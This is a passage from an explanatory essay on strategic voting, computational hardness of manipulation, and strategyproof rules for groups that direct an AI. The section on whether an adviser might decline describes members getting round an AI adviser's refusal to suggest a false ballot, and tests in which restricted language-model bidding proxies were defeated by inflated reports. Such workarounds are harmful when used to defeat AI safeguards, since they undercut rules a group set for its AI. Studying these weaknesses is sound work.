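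Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, challenge the assumption that people can find their best strategies. If people can't, a procedure that sometimes rewards lying may do better than any procedure under which honesty is always the best strategy. Conitzer gives an example that amounts to choosing a team of fixed size from a list of people, some of whom can't work together.

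One member reports wanting either a particular team or any team without a conflict. A second person reports nothing. When the member has no particular team in mind, a team without a conflict is worth 1 to the member and 0 to the second person, and a team with a conflict is worth 0 to the member and 2 to the second person. If a team without a conflict exists, a procedure that gives the member no reason to lie must choose one, for a total value of 1. If it didn't, the member would pretend to want a particular team without a conflict. Finding such a team is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known method is fast on every case.

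Suppose the organiser instead picks a team with a conflict unless the member asks for a particular team. A member who can find a team without a conflict asks for it, and the total value is 1, as before. A member who can't find one gets a team with a conflict, and the total is 2. The organiser avoids the hard problem and does no worse than with the best honest procedure.

A capable AI adviser would reduce this advantage by finding the right lie more often. In this example the organiser would still do at least as well as under the honest procedure, but other procedures that reward lying may not guarantee that. On the five-member board, finding the right lie is easy even without an adviser, because the member has only six ballots to try.

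### How much members tell their proxies

Honest reporting can also fail because it takes too much work. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that the revelation principle can break down when communicating one's full preferences takes too much effort. A member who uses a proxy to save time may face this problem, since explaining every preference to the proxy could take longer than voting.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two members who each decide how much to reveal to their own AI proxy. Each proxy starts with a guess about what people in general want. The more a member reveals, the further the proxy's position moves from this guess toward the member's true preference. The decision is the average of the two proxies' positions. Each member wants the decision to be close to their own preference but also wants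 to spend little effort on disclosure.

For example, suppose two directors are choosing how many months of reserves a charity should hold, and the proxies start from a guess of six months. Each director's loss is the squared distance in months between the decision and what they want, plus an effort cost of −ln(1 − α) for revealing a share α of their preference. Chen and colleagues use this cost formula in their simulations. The equilibria are:

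| What the directors want | Share each reveals | Decision through proxies | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months and 3 months | 89% and 89% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 9 months and 9 months | 67% and 67% | 8 months | 9 months |
| 9 months and 6.5 months | 81% and 0% | 7.2 months | 7.75 months |

Directors who disagree reveal more, because each has to counter the other's influence. Directors who agree rely on each other's disclosure, and both end up with less than they want. In the last row, the director whose preference is close to the proxy's initial guess does better by saying nothing than by attending in person. Whoever sets that guess therefore has some influence over the decision.

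Chen and colleagues find that nobody reveals everything, though this follows from their assumption that full disclosure brings an infinite loss. They also find that the two members' combined loss from the decision itself is never lower with proxies than when they attend in person. Proxies can still be better overall if attending takes enough time.

Members in this model can choose how much to tell their proxies, but they can't lie. If they could, the director who wants nine months could counter a colleague who wants three with less effort. Claiming to want 15 months would bring the average to nine if the proxies believed both directors. The model therefore describes how effort limits honest disclosure, and it can't show whether members would be honest with their proxies.

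### When every member has an adviser

On the five-member board, one A supporter can elect A by reporting A, C, B. The two B supporters cannot prevent this. The A supporters' ballots already give A 6 points. B can get at most 6 points and would lose the tie-break, and C can get at most 5.

If all three A supporters misreport, the B supporters can defeat A by both ranking the options C, B, A. The totals are then A 6, B 2 and C 7, so C wins, although every member prefers B to C. The table shows the winner for different combinations of ballots.

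| A supporters who report A, C, B | Both B supporters vote honestly | Both B supporters report C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | A |
| One | A | A |
| Two | A | A |
| Three | A | C |

The three A supporters want one or two of them to misreport, but not all three. If their advisers can coordinate, A is certain to win. If each adviser separately recommends the misreport that would work if everyone else voted honestly, all three misreport, and C can win.

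The B supporters also take a risk, because if they switch to C, B, A and the A supporters are honest, A wins, which is the B supporters' last choice. Suppose the B supporters act together, each A supporter's adviser chooses independently, and every member values their second choice halfway between their first and last. In one equilibrium, each A supporter misreports with probability 56%, and the B supporters switch with probability 24%. A then wins 89% of the time, B 7% and C 4%.

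Giving everybody an adviser therefore does little for the B supporters in this vote, because the rule gives A supporters a chance to gain by voting strategically and gives B supporters almost none. Honest ballots would have elected B every time.

Over many votes, equal access to advisers looks fairer, because each member will sometimes be the one who can gain by voting strategically. If only one member has an adviser, that member gets all the gains.

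But members would also misreport more often. In the earlier figures for five members using the Borda rule, a single member with a well-informed adviser would find an opening to misreport in 9.6% of votes. If all five had such advisers, at least one would find an opening in 28.5% of votes. In those votes, an average of 1.7 members have an opening, so their misreports may interfere with each other, as they do on the board.

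Even without collisions, the average member loses, because the other four together lose more from a successful misreport than the member who casts it gains. Taking turns would spread these gains and losses evenly, but the group would still lose half a Borda point each time on average. Members may accept that loss to stop one colleague from always having the advantage, though they would do better if nobody misreported.

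Conitzer and Walsh describe two further drawbacks of strategic voting. It wastes effort even if everyone does it equally well, though AI advice that is easy to get would reduce this waste. A popular option can also lose because everybody expects it to lose. Advisers could make this worse if they all rely on the same mistaken forecast, since members who follow the advice would make the forecast come true.

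In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) simulated elections in which every voter was a learning agent. Up to 40 voters chose a committee from up to 20 candidates by listing those they approved of. In elections designed to reward misreporting, agents given everyone's preferences learned to misreport their own, often by leaving out their favourite candidate.

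By contrast, agents that knew only their own preferences approved their few favourite candidates and never skipped one they liked better than one they approved. But they usually approved too few for the good of the group. Across 576 experiments, Bürgermeister and colleagues found that requiring each voter to approve at least 40% as many candidates as the committee has seats improved overall welfare in about half of the cases and reduced it in only 3%.

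These were committee elections with approval ballots, so they are an imperfect guide to a board choosing one plan, but they suggest that the forecast matters more than the number of advisers. Lehtinen's simulations, in which many poorly informed strategic voters often improved the result, also suggest this. On a small board whose members know each other well, forecasts are likely to be good, and the harm from extra misreporting probably outweighs the benefit of equal access.

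### Whether an adviser might decline

An AI adviser might refuse to recommend a false ballot because its developer trained it to or the group told it to. A member can easily get around the refusal by asking who would win under each of the six possible ballots, a counting question that an auditor might also ask. The member can also claim that A, C, B is their true ranking and ask for help with an honest ballot.

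Restricting a proxy runs into a similar problem. Dube proves that if a restriction stops a proxy from getting an honest member the best result within its reach, and some other report would still get that result, then honesty is not the member's best policy. In a bidding example, a proxy should bid half of what an item is worth to the proxy's owner, but a safety rule caps bids at 40% of the value the owner reports. The owner can get the proxy to bid the right amount by overstating the value by 25%.

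Dube also tested language models from five providers as bidding proxies under a cap. With every model, honest reports left gains unclaimed, and inflated reports recovered them.

The same reasoning applies if a board forbids its proxies to cast anything except the ranking a member describes. An A supporter can no longer tell the truth and have the proxy work out the misreport. But A can still win if the member lies to the proxy and describes their ranking as A, C, B.

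An adviser's refusal could still prevent some misreports. A member who would follow a suggestion to rank C above B may not bother to work it out alone, or may be unwilling to lie to the adviser to get it. In the earlier model, both reactions raise k. But if only some advisers refuse, members who use the ones that don't gain an advantage. A board can prevent this among its official advisers by giving every member the same one with the same instructions, though it can't stop a member from consulting another AI or trying the six ballots by hand.

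## Deciding whether to rely on misreports being hard to compute

With three options, a member without an adviser can try all six possible ballots by hand, but with ten options there are 3,628,800. A group might therefore hope to find a rule that makes profitable misreports too slow to compute, even though the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that they exist.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed this defence in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They described a voting rule that voters can manipulate in principle but perhaps not in practice, because even a voter who knows all the other ballots may need too long to work out from them how to misreport. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies the same argument to leaderboards that rank AI models.

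### What NP-hardness promises

A false ballot is easy to check by adding it to the others and recounting, but finding one that works may be much harder. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can also solve in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. A typical NP-hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.

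If P and NP are different, and finding a false ballot that helps the voter is NP-hard under some rule, then no method can find one in polynomial time in every election. A method could still be fast in 999 elections out of 1,000, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case.

Nobody has published a proof that P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart. In response, the computer scientist Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). It had been 97% until the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that certain NP-hard problems take exponential time. Some of these problems therefore take fewer steps than theorists had assumed, but as far as anyone knows, the number is still more than polynomial.

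Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished results, which is no basis for choosing a voting rule. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. A group choosing a rule can reasonably assume that P ≠ NP, but it is much more doubtful that worst-case hardness is of any use to the group.

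### Finding a false Borda ballot quickly

Bartholdi and colleagues also showed that many common rules have no such protection against a single member who knows the other ballots. Their "greedy" method builds the false ballot from the top down:

1. Rank the option you want to elect first.
2. In the next place, put any remaining option that can stand there without beating it.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no remaining option fits, no ballot can elect the option you want.

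Suppose one member of the five-member board supports A, and the other four ballots give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. Ranking A first brings it to 6. Putting B second would give B 7 points and the win, so C goes second instead, which brings it to only 3. B goes last and stays at 6, and A wins the tie-break. The method has found the ballot A, C, B after testing three placements.

Under the Borda rule, this method never misses a ballot that works. Suppose it got stuck although some successful ballot existed. Let X be the unplaced option that the successful ballot ranks highest. All the other unplaced options are below X on that ballot, so X gets at least as many points there as it would in the next open place. The successful ballot doesn't let X beat the favourite, so putting X in the open place wouldn't either, and the method would have put it there instead of getting stuck.

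The same argument covers plurality, minimax and Copeland's rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. It also covers a rule that adds a third of the Borda score to a fifth of the Copeland score and two-sevenths of the minimax score, so a group can't protect itself by combining these rules. Minimax did well against Holliday and colleagues' neural networks because the networks lacked information about the other ballots. A member who has that information can do the calculation easily.

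### Rules that defeat the greedy method

Under instant-runoff voting, a voter can sometimes help an option win by not ranking it first. Suppose three members rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, and two rank C, B, A. If two options tie for elimination, the one later in the alphabet is eliminated. On honest ballots, C is eliminated, its two ballots pass to B, and B beats A by four to three. If one A supporter instead reports C, A, B, then C has three first places and A and B have two each, so B is eliminated. Its two ballots pass to A, which beats C by four to three.

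The greedy method would have missed this. It starts by ranking A first, and B wins with every such ballot, so the method returns the answer that A can't win. The member has to consider the order of elimination, and the number of possible orders grows with the number of options. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that finding a ballot that makes a chosen option win is NP-hard for a single voter when the number of options has no limit. They wrote that instant-runoff was apparently the only rule in actual use that resists manipulation in this way.

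The rule in the 1989 paper comes from chess. It uses Copeland's score and breaks ties in favour of the option whose defeated rivals have the highest total Copeland score. Under this rule, moving a favourite up the ballot can hurt its chances, because doing so may raise the tie-break score of a rival that beats it.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this rule is hard to manipulate by turning a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, a list of three statements about the variables, contains at least one true statement. Each variable becomes a pair of candidates, "true" and "false", whose head-to-head contest is still open. Each clause becomes a rival that catches up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three of its statements are false. The favourite therefore wins outright exactly when the results of the open contests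 solve the puzzle. A fast method for manipulating the election would also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

### Coalitions and unequal votes

Under some rules, a successful misreport is easy for one member to compute but hard for several to compute together. Under the Borda rule, members of a coalition must divide the lower places on their ballots among rivals so that none collects too many points. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018) list this problem as NP-hard in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*. Under minimax, the coalition's problem is hard with as few as two members.

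If members have different numbers of votes, the problem can be hard with only three options. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for the Borda rule and instant-runoff in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002). In a small case of their Borda construction, 22 members have one vote each, and 11 rank A, B, C while 11 rank B, A, C. Three allies with 6, 6 and 12 votes want C to win.

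If all the allies rank C first, C has 48 points. A and B have 33 each from the other members, and the allies' second-place rankings add 24 points, split between A and B. C loses ties, so it wins only if neither A nor B gets more than 14 of those points. The allies therefore have to split their votes 12 and 12, with the largest ranking C, A, B and the two smaller ones ranking C, B, A. In general, such a coalition must divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem.

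A program can work out how to divide 40 allies into two groups without trying all of the roughly 550 billion ways to do it. It can go through the allies one at a time and keep a list of the vote totals that some group of them could reach. If each ally has up to 5,000 votes, this takes about eight million steps, which a computer can do quickly. The problem becomes hard only if the vote counts are enormous and the split has to be exact.

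Working out how to block an option is also often easier than working out how to elect one. Under Borda, Copeland and minimax, a coalition that only wants to stop option H can take each other option in turn, rank it first and H last on all its ballots, and recount. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that if none of these attempts works, no other way of voting will, even when some votes count more than others. Members who fear one AI action more than they want any other can therefore easily work out how to vote against it.

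### Short lists remove the protection

All the hardness results for one member with full information need a long list of options. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that with a fixed number of options, one member has a fixed number of possible ballots and can try them all. The table assumes a computer that can count the vote for a million ballots per second. The last column gives the largest number of placements the greedy method tests when looking for a Borda ballot that elects a particular option.

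| Options | Possible ballots | Time to try them all | Greedy placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | less than a millisecond | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | less than a millisecond | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4 seconds | 45 |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days | 105 |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 77,000 years | 190 |

Trying every possible ballot stops being practical somewhere between ten and fifteen options. Up to that point, the voting rule makes little difference, because a program only has to be able to count votes under it. Most boards that direct an AI will probably vote on fewer than ten plans. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues kept their test of language models to five options or fewer so that finding the right answers would never be the obstacle.

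A short list of options also helps coalitions whose members have equal votes. It doesn't matter which member casts which ballot, so a program only has to decide how many members cast each one. Three allies choosing among three options have 56 combinations of ballots, and 100 allies have about 97 million, which the same computer could check in about a minute and a half.

With more than 15 options, instant-runoff still gives less protection than the number of possible rankings suggests. Conitzer found a method for a single voter that follows the count round by round instead of trying complete rankings. In the worst case, its work grows in proportion to the number of voters times 1.62ᵐ, where m is the number of options. For 20 options, 1.62ᵐ is about 15,500.

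### How rare the hard elections are

With 128 options, even 1.62ᵐ exceeds 10²⁶, which would be prohibitive. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, Walsh (2009) tested whether real searches take anything like that long. He improved Conitzer's method and used it to check whether one voter who knows all the other ballots could make a randomly chosen option win. He tested 1,000 elections for each combination of sizes, with up to 128 options and up to 128 other voters.

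When every ranking was equally likely, the search grew by about 0.8% per extra option. At that rate, adding 100 options slightly more than doubles the work. When voters tended to agree, the growth was about 0.1% per option. Walsh also sampled ballots from two real votes, one by ten teams of scientists choosing among 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft and one by a university hiring committee. Across millions of elections, the program always took at most a few minutes, and usually seconds, to find a successful ballot or prove that none existed.

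The slowest searches came from elections with many voters and many options, where a single voter could almost never change the result, so the hard cases offer almost no protection. The experiments are limited because the two real datasets contained only ten ballots each, and Walsh had to reuse ballots to create larger elections. The paper also left open whether manipulation by coalitions is equally easy under instant-runoff.

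Walsh describes work by Procaccia and Rosenschein on coalitions under rules that award points by rank, such as Borda. In the models they studied, a coalition that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters almost never succeeds in a large election, while one that grows faster almost always can. The difficulty of computing a misreport can therefore matter only for coalitions that grow at about the same rate as the square root. A simple greedy procedure also finds the coalition's ballots, and it is less likely to fail as the group grows.

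*How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) extended this pattern to almost all common rules, including instant-runoff. With a fixed list of options and a large number n of voters, the number of ballots that someone must change to get a given result is almost always zero, roughly proportional to √n, roughly proportional to n, or infinite because the result is impossible. An organiser in a group of 10,000 therefore knows, without calculating anything, that a feasible plan will probably take either on the order of a hundred ballots or thousands. The theorem doesn't establish which case applies or how large a group has to be before the pattern appears.

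Walsh did find some hard elections in earlier experiments with the veto rule and unequal votes. They occurred when the other voters' ballots were highly correlated and left the result finely balanced, so the coalition had to divide its votes with almost no error. Adding just one voter with an independent ballot made the problem easy again.

### What the quantitative theorems guarantee

All this evidence concerns particular rules, but several theorems also limit the prospects for designing a rule under which misreports are almost always hard to find. They strengthen Gibbard–Satterthwaite, which shows only that misreports sometimes benefit the voter, by giving lower bounds on how often they do.

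Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved the first of these in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. They pointed out that a result about three options can't show that manipulation is easy to compute, since the calculation is already easy when a voter has only six possible ballots to compare. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) covered four or more options in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, but only for neutral rules, which treat all options alike. The board's rule isn't neutral, because it breaks ties in favour of the earlier letter.

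Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. Take any voting rule for n members and k options, where k is at least 3. Let ε be a number such that one would have to change the winner in at least a share ε of all preference profiles to turn the rule into one that nobody can manipulate. If every profile is equally likely, the probability that at least one member has a profitable misreport is at least

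ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

The bound holds even if members may only reorder up to four neighbouring options on their true ranking.

For a group of realistic size, this bound is useless. Since ε can't be greater than 1, the bound for five members and three options is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁵. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that at least one of the 7,776 possible profiles is manipulable, and under the Borda rule 2,220 of them are. For a thousand members and ten options, the bound is at most 1 in 10⁴⁰⁶. The bound by Isaksson and colleagues, ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰), is much better for neutral rules but is still at most 1 in 10⁴³ for that group. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimise them.

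The theorem shows that, under any voting rule far from the unmanipulable ones, profitable misreports cannot become exponentially rare as the number of members and options grows. Such rarity would have given voting rules a protection similar to that of encryption, where the effort of breaking a code can grow exponentially with the length of the key while the effort of using it grows slowly. The theorem also implies that if one picks a profile, a member and a block of four neighbouring options at random, and shuffles the block, the chance of a profitable misreport shrinks only polynomially. Isaksson and colleagues concluded from their version that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

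Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why the computational defence might still work, and Mossel and Rácz have since dealt with one of them, the restriction to neutral rules. The two that remain are that real preferences are not uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few members in a few profiles can easily find a misreport. Walsh's experiments partly answer both for instant-runoff, because they included correlated and real ballots and tested a specific voter. For a practical decision, these experiments deserve more weight than the theorems.

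### Long policies

The defence may not work any better when members vote on a long policy for the AI. If each of 60 clauses can be in or out, there are more than a quintillion possible policies. No member could rank them all, so members would probably vote yes or no on each clause, with the majority deciding. A member whose view of one clause depends on which others pass may then gain by voting against their own preference on some clauses.

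With 60 clauses, there are as many possible ballots as policies, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. But one ballot can change only the clauses on which the other members are tied. If the other four members of a board vote yes or no at random, they tie on 37.5% of the clauses, or about 22. That leaves about four million combinations, which take a few seconds to try. In a group of 101, the other hundred members would tie on about five clauses, leaving 32 combinations.

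Working out what the AI would do under each combination could take much longer, but honest members have the same difficulty when deciding what they want. More elaborate rules that judge whole policies might be harder to manipulate, but the votes may also be harder to count. Conitzer and Sandholm note that under some theoretical rules, even finding the winner is NP-hard, and a group that needs the AI to act on the result can't use a rule like that.

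### Missing information about other ballots

The results so far mostly assume that the member knows every other ballot. Dey and colleagues studied members who know only part of each colleague's ranking, for instance that someone prefers A to B but not where C ranks. Under the Borda rule, it is NP-hard for one such member to find a ballot that elects their favourite in at least one case consistent with what they know. It is also hard to find a ballot that works in every case where any ballot would. Both results hold even if only a few comparisons are missing from each colleague's ranking. Under plurality and the veto rule, the calculations stay easy.

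But a cautious member wants a ballot that works in every possible case, and Dey and colleagues found a fast method for finding one under the Borda rule. Such a member may need little information. Suppose an A supporter on the five-member board knows only that two colleagues rank A first and two rank B first. If this member reports the order A, C, B, then A is certain to win, because A gets at least 6 points, B at most 6 and C at most 5, however the others rank their remaining options.

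A member may also have a forecast that gives probabilities for the other ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that if the problem is already hard for a coalition with unequal votes and full information, this uncertainty can make it NP-hard even for one member with an ordinary vote. That result applies to exact answers, which a member rarely needs. An adviser can sample sets of ballots from its forecast and count each set with each ballot the member is considering, which gives a close estimate of that ballot's chance of success. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) also raises the possibility of replacing hard probability calculations with easier best-case or worst-case ones.

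Voters' poor information can still protect a vote against misreports, mainly because it leads to bad forecasts. The A supporter who knew nothing about the other ballots did worse on average by demoting B, and more computing power would not have changed that.

### What AI help changes

Conitzer and Sandholm predicted in 2002 that strategic voting would become more of a problem once software did the voting. An expert would have to design the voting algorithm only once, and anyone could then copy it to many agents, including those representing unsophisticated people. Human errors and emotions would no longer interfere with strategic voting. The researchers saw this as a reason to look for voting rules that make useful misreports hard to compute.

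Their forecast is more plausible now, because nobody has to write and distribute a special program. A member can describe the rule and the expected ballots to a general-purpose AI and ask it to write the search. There is still no good evidence on how many members would do this, and members who dislike lying wouldn't do it just because the calculation is faster.

For a short list of options, computers could easily calculate a useful misreport long before language models existed. The greedy method for the Borda rule dates from 1989. AI doesn't change the mathematics, but it means members no longer need to understand the rule, know the method or be able to program it. That difficulty probably held back many parents in Boston. However, a group could never measure it or count on it, and it stopped some members while leaving others free to gain at their expense.

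For long lists, AI could also improve the methods for finding a useful misreport. Aaronson describes a new algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song for a classic network problem, and says its main ideas came entirely from AI. No such advance could make an NP-hard problem easy in every case unless P = NP. But a member only needs a method that usually works in elections like the board's, and Walsh had one for instant-runoff in 2009.

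A board with ten options or fewer should therefore assume that any member who can predict the other ballots can also find the best reply to them. If the board favors instant-runoff, the low rates of manipulable profiles in Green-Armytage's and Durand's data are a better reason to choose it than NP-hardness. With more options, relying on hardness has another drawback, because the board's own tests would require the same difficult search. The board could then struggle to find out how often its rule rewards misreports, while a member who wants to exploit the rule has to solve only the current election.

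## Choosing a rule under which honesty pays, and what it costs

A board that can't stop its members from finding ways to gain by misreporting their preferences can choose a rule under which no misreport helps. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, if there are three or more options, the board must then limit which options can win, assume that members' preferences follow a pattern, or leave the result partly to chance.

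Every strategyproof rule gives each member a menu, as Wojtowicz and colleagues put it, following a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The menu is the set of results the member could bring about, given the other members' ballots. The rule gives the member their favourite result on the menu, so lying can only get them a different one from the same menu. The Borda rule doesn't always do this. On the five-member board, an A supporter could bring about A but gets B by voting honestly.

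### Letting only two options win

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but somebody has to choose the two options. On the five-member board, that choice settles the result.

| Options on the ballot | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 3 to 2 |
| A and C | A | 3 to 2 |
| B and C | B | 5 to 0 |

A chair who supports B only has to leave A off the ballot, and the vote will even look unanimous.

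The members could vote on which pair to use, but then three results are possible again, so the theorem applies to the whole procedure. A series of head-to-head votes has the same problem. Suppose two members rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the option that enters last wins, and whoever sets the order can choose the winner.

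A group can limit this power by always making "the AI does nothing" one of the two options. The person who drafts the other option still has an advantage, because if they know the members' views, they can propose the plan they like best among those that a majority prefers to inaction.

### The median rule

A board can keep all three options if they can be ordered along a line that fits everyone's preferences. Suppose A, B and C are a small, a medium and a large budget. Each member has a favourite and likes the other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. Under the median rule, members name only their favourites, and the middle one in order of size wins. On the five-member board the favourites are A, A, A, B and B, so A wins.

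The two B supporters can't change this. If they report C instead, the middle favourite is still A. In general, a member who wants a larger budget than the median can't raise the result by misreporting, only lower it or leave it unchanged. With an odd number of members, the median also beats every other option head to head. More than half of the members have a favourite at or below it, so they prefer it to anything larger, and the same argument applies to anything smaller.

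The board can also use a position other than the middle. If the options run from cautious to bold, a board of five can pick the second most cautious favourite, so that a plan wins only if at least four members want something at least as bold. This rule is strategyproof for the same reason. If C were the most cautious option, the favourites in order would be B, B, A, A, A, and B would win. This rule may be better than a bare majority for an AI action that nobody can undo.

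The drawback of the median rule is that it assumes every member's ranking fits the line. Only four of the six possible rankings do, so if all rankings are equally likely, all five members fit it in just 13% of profiles. A single exception can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose a member thinks a half-funded project is worse than none and ranks the budgets C, A, B, while the others' favourites are A, A, B and C. Honestly reporting C makes the median B, this member's last choice, so they do better by reporting A, which makes the median A.

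Budgets can often be ordered along a line, but spending plans that differ in purpose as well as size usually can't. The median method for preferences learned from comparisons relies on a similar restriction.

### Drawing a ballot at random

Random dictatorship works with any rankings and any number of options. The board draws one ballot at random and follows its first choice, so A wins with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A member who ranks their second choice first moves a fifth of the probability from their favourite to an option they like less, and changes nothing else.

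A voting rule is strategyproof if no member can ever raise the expected value of the result to them by misreporting their ranking, whatever values lie behind it. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every such rule is a lottery over rules under which only one fixed member's ballot counts and rules under which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other option, it has to draw one member by lottery and choose that member's top option. If the rule also treats all members equally, each has the same chance of being drawn.

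The board could use several lotteries that meet Gibbard's definition:

| Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot and follow its first choice | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Draw two options and take a majority vote | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Draw an option in proportion to its Borda points | 40% | 47% | 13% |

The last lottery is a strategyproof version of the Borda rule. An A supporter who reports A, C, B moves a fifteenth of the probability from B to C, so the misreport that elected A under the ordinary rule now only does harm. But C can win even though all five members prefer B to it. Drawing two options can also go wrong, because the draw would leave A out a third of the time even if A were everyone's favourite.

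Random dictatorship avoids those results but ignores compromises. Suppose Kim ranks A, B, C and Lee ranks C, B, A, and both value their favourite at 1, B at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected value of 0.5, while choosing B would give each 0.9. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule for three or more options can rule out such losses only by making one fixed member the dictator. He considered all these lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

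Relying less on chance doesn't help. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms*, proved that if a rule respects unanimity and doesn't leave "too much" to chance, it is either manipulable or dictatorial. For example, if the board kept the Borda rule and tossed a coin to break ties, the A supporter's false ballot would raise A's chance of winning from zero to one half.

Members also have to rank every option without ties. Someone who cares only about stopping C may be indifferent between A and B, and if the board draws that ballot, something else must decide between the two. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of handling such ties keeps the rule both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

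A lottery is easiest to accept when the AI makes many small decisions that the group can reverse. Over 100 such decisions, the A supporters would get their way about 60 times and the B supporters about 40 times, which many people would consider fairer than the majority winning every time. If an action is irreversible, the losing side can't undo it by winning a later draw. One member of the board who wants a disastrous action has a 20% chance of getting it, even if the other four rank it last. If that member votes for it every month for a year, the chance that it happens within the year is 93%.

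For irreversible actions, then, a lottery is suitable only if the group could accept every option in the draw. The group has to remove dangerous options before the vote and without using the ballots, because otherwise the removal becomes part of the voting rule.

### Making members pay for their influence

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, members report what each option is worth to them in euros, and the option with the highest total wins. Each member then pays the amount by which their participation made the others worse off, according to the others' reports.

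Suppose each A supporter on the board values A at €100, B at €40 and C at nothing, and each B supporter values B at €100, C at €50 and A at nothing. The totals are €300 for A, €320 for B and €100 for C, so B wins. Without one of the B supporters, A would have won, and the other four would have had €300 of value instead of €220. Each B supporter therefore pays the €80 difference. The A supporters pay nothing, because none of them changed the result.

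An A supporter could make A win by claiming that B is worth nothing to them. But the other four together value B at €280 and A at €200, so the liar would have to pay €80 for an improvement worth €60. The other members' reports set this member's menu, which is B for free or A for €80, and an honest report gets them the option they prefer.

The theorem does not apply to this method because the method assumes that people's preferences take a restricted form. Each result is a plan together with a set of payments, and the method assumes that everybody prefers to pay less and can put a price on each plan.

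The amount a member reports depends on their wealth as well as on how much they care, so richer members have more influence. Members can also collude. If two A supporters each claim that A is worth €1,000 to them, A wins by so much that neither claim alone changes the result, and nobody pays anything. The €160 also has to leave the group, because if the board gave it to the A supporters, one of them could raise both payments by €10 by claiming that A was worth €110. Charging a charity's trustees personally for influence would also be hard to defend, since they are deciding about other people's money.

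### Voting question by question

A group can also vote on the many choices an AI will face instead of on whole plans. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out when this is strategyproof. They assume that an AI repeatedly chooses between two options described by a list of features, and that a person's valuation is a weighted sum of those features.

Suppose a charity's AI agent plans food deliveries, and two kinds of choice come up equally often. In the first, one route delivers 4 more meals than the other but takes 2 more volunteer hours. In the second, one route delivers 2 more meals but takes 6 more hours. If we write meals first and hours saved second, the differences are (4, −2) and (2, −6).

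Let α be the difference between the options in a choice, and p the probability that the AI takes the first one. The AI's impact vector is

ψ = the average of (p − ½)α over all the choices it will face

The impact vector gives the average effect of the AI's choices compared with tossing a coin. An AI that always takes the extra meals in the first kind of choice and always saves the hours in the second has the impact vector (0.5, 1). On average, it delivers half a meal more and saves one hour more per choice than a coin toss would.

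A person's welfare is the sum of the entries of ψ, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Welfare is therefore linear in ψ, even if the model's choices depend on its parameters in a complicated way. Any mixture of two achievable impact vectors is also achievable, so finding the model with the highest total welfare is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely.

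Now suppose three members of the board value a meal and an hour at 1 each, and the other two value a meal at 4 and an hour at 1. The agent just described is worth 1.5 to each of the three and 3 to each of the two, or 10.5 in total. No other agent has a higher total. But if the board maximises the total of the reported values, one of the two members who care more about meals can raise their own welfare from 3 to 4 by claiming to value a meal at 9, because the agent will then take the extra meals in both kinds of choice.

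Wojtowicz and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only which side each member takes on each question. Their rules must follow a unanimous vote and must never make an option less likely when one more member supports it. Every such rule is strategyproof, meaning that members do best by voting honestly on each question. This is because a member's welfare is a sum over the questions, and their vote on one question affects only that part of the sum. Under majority voting, the board in the example gets the best agent, and claiming to value a meal at 9 changes nothing.

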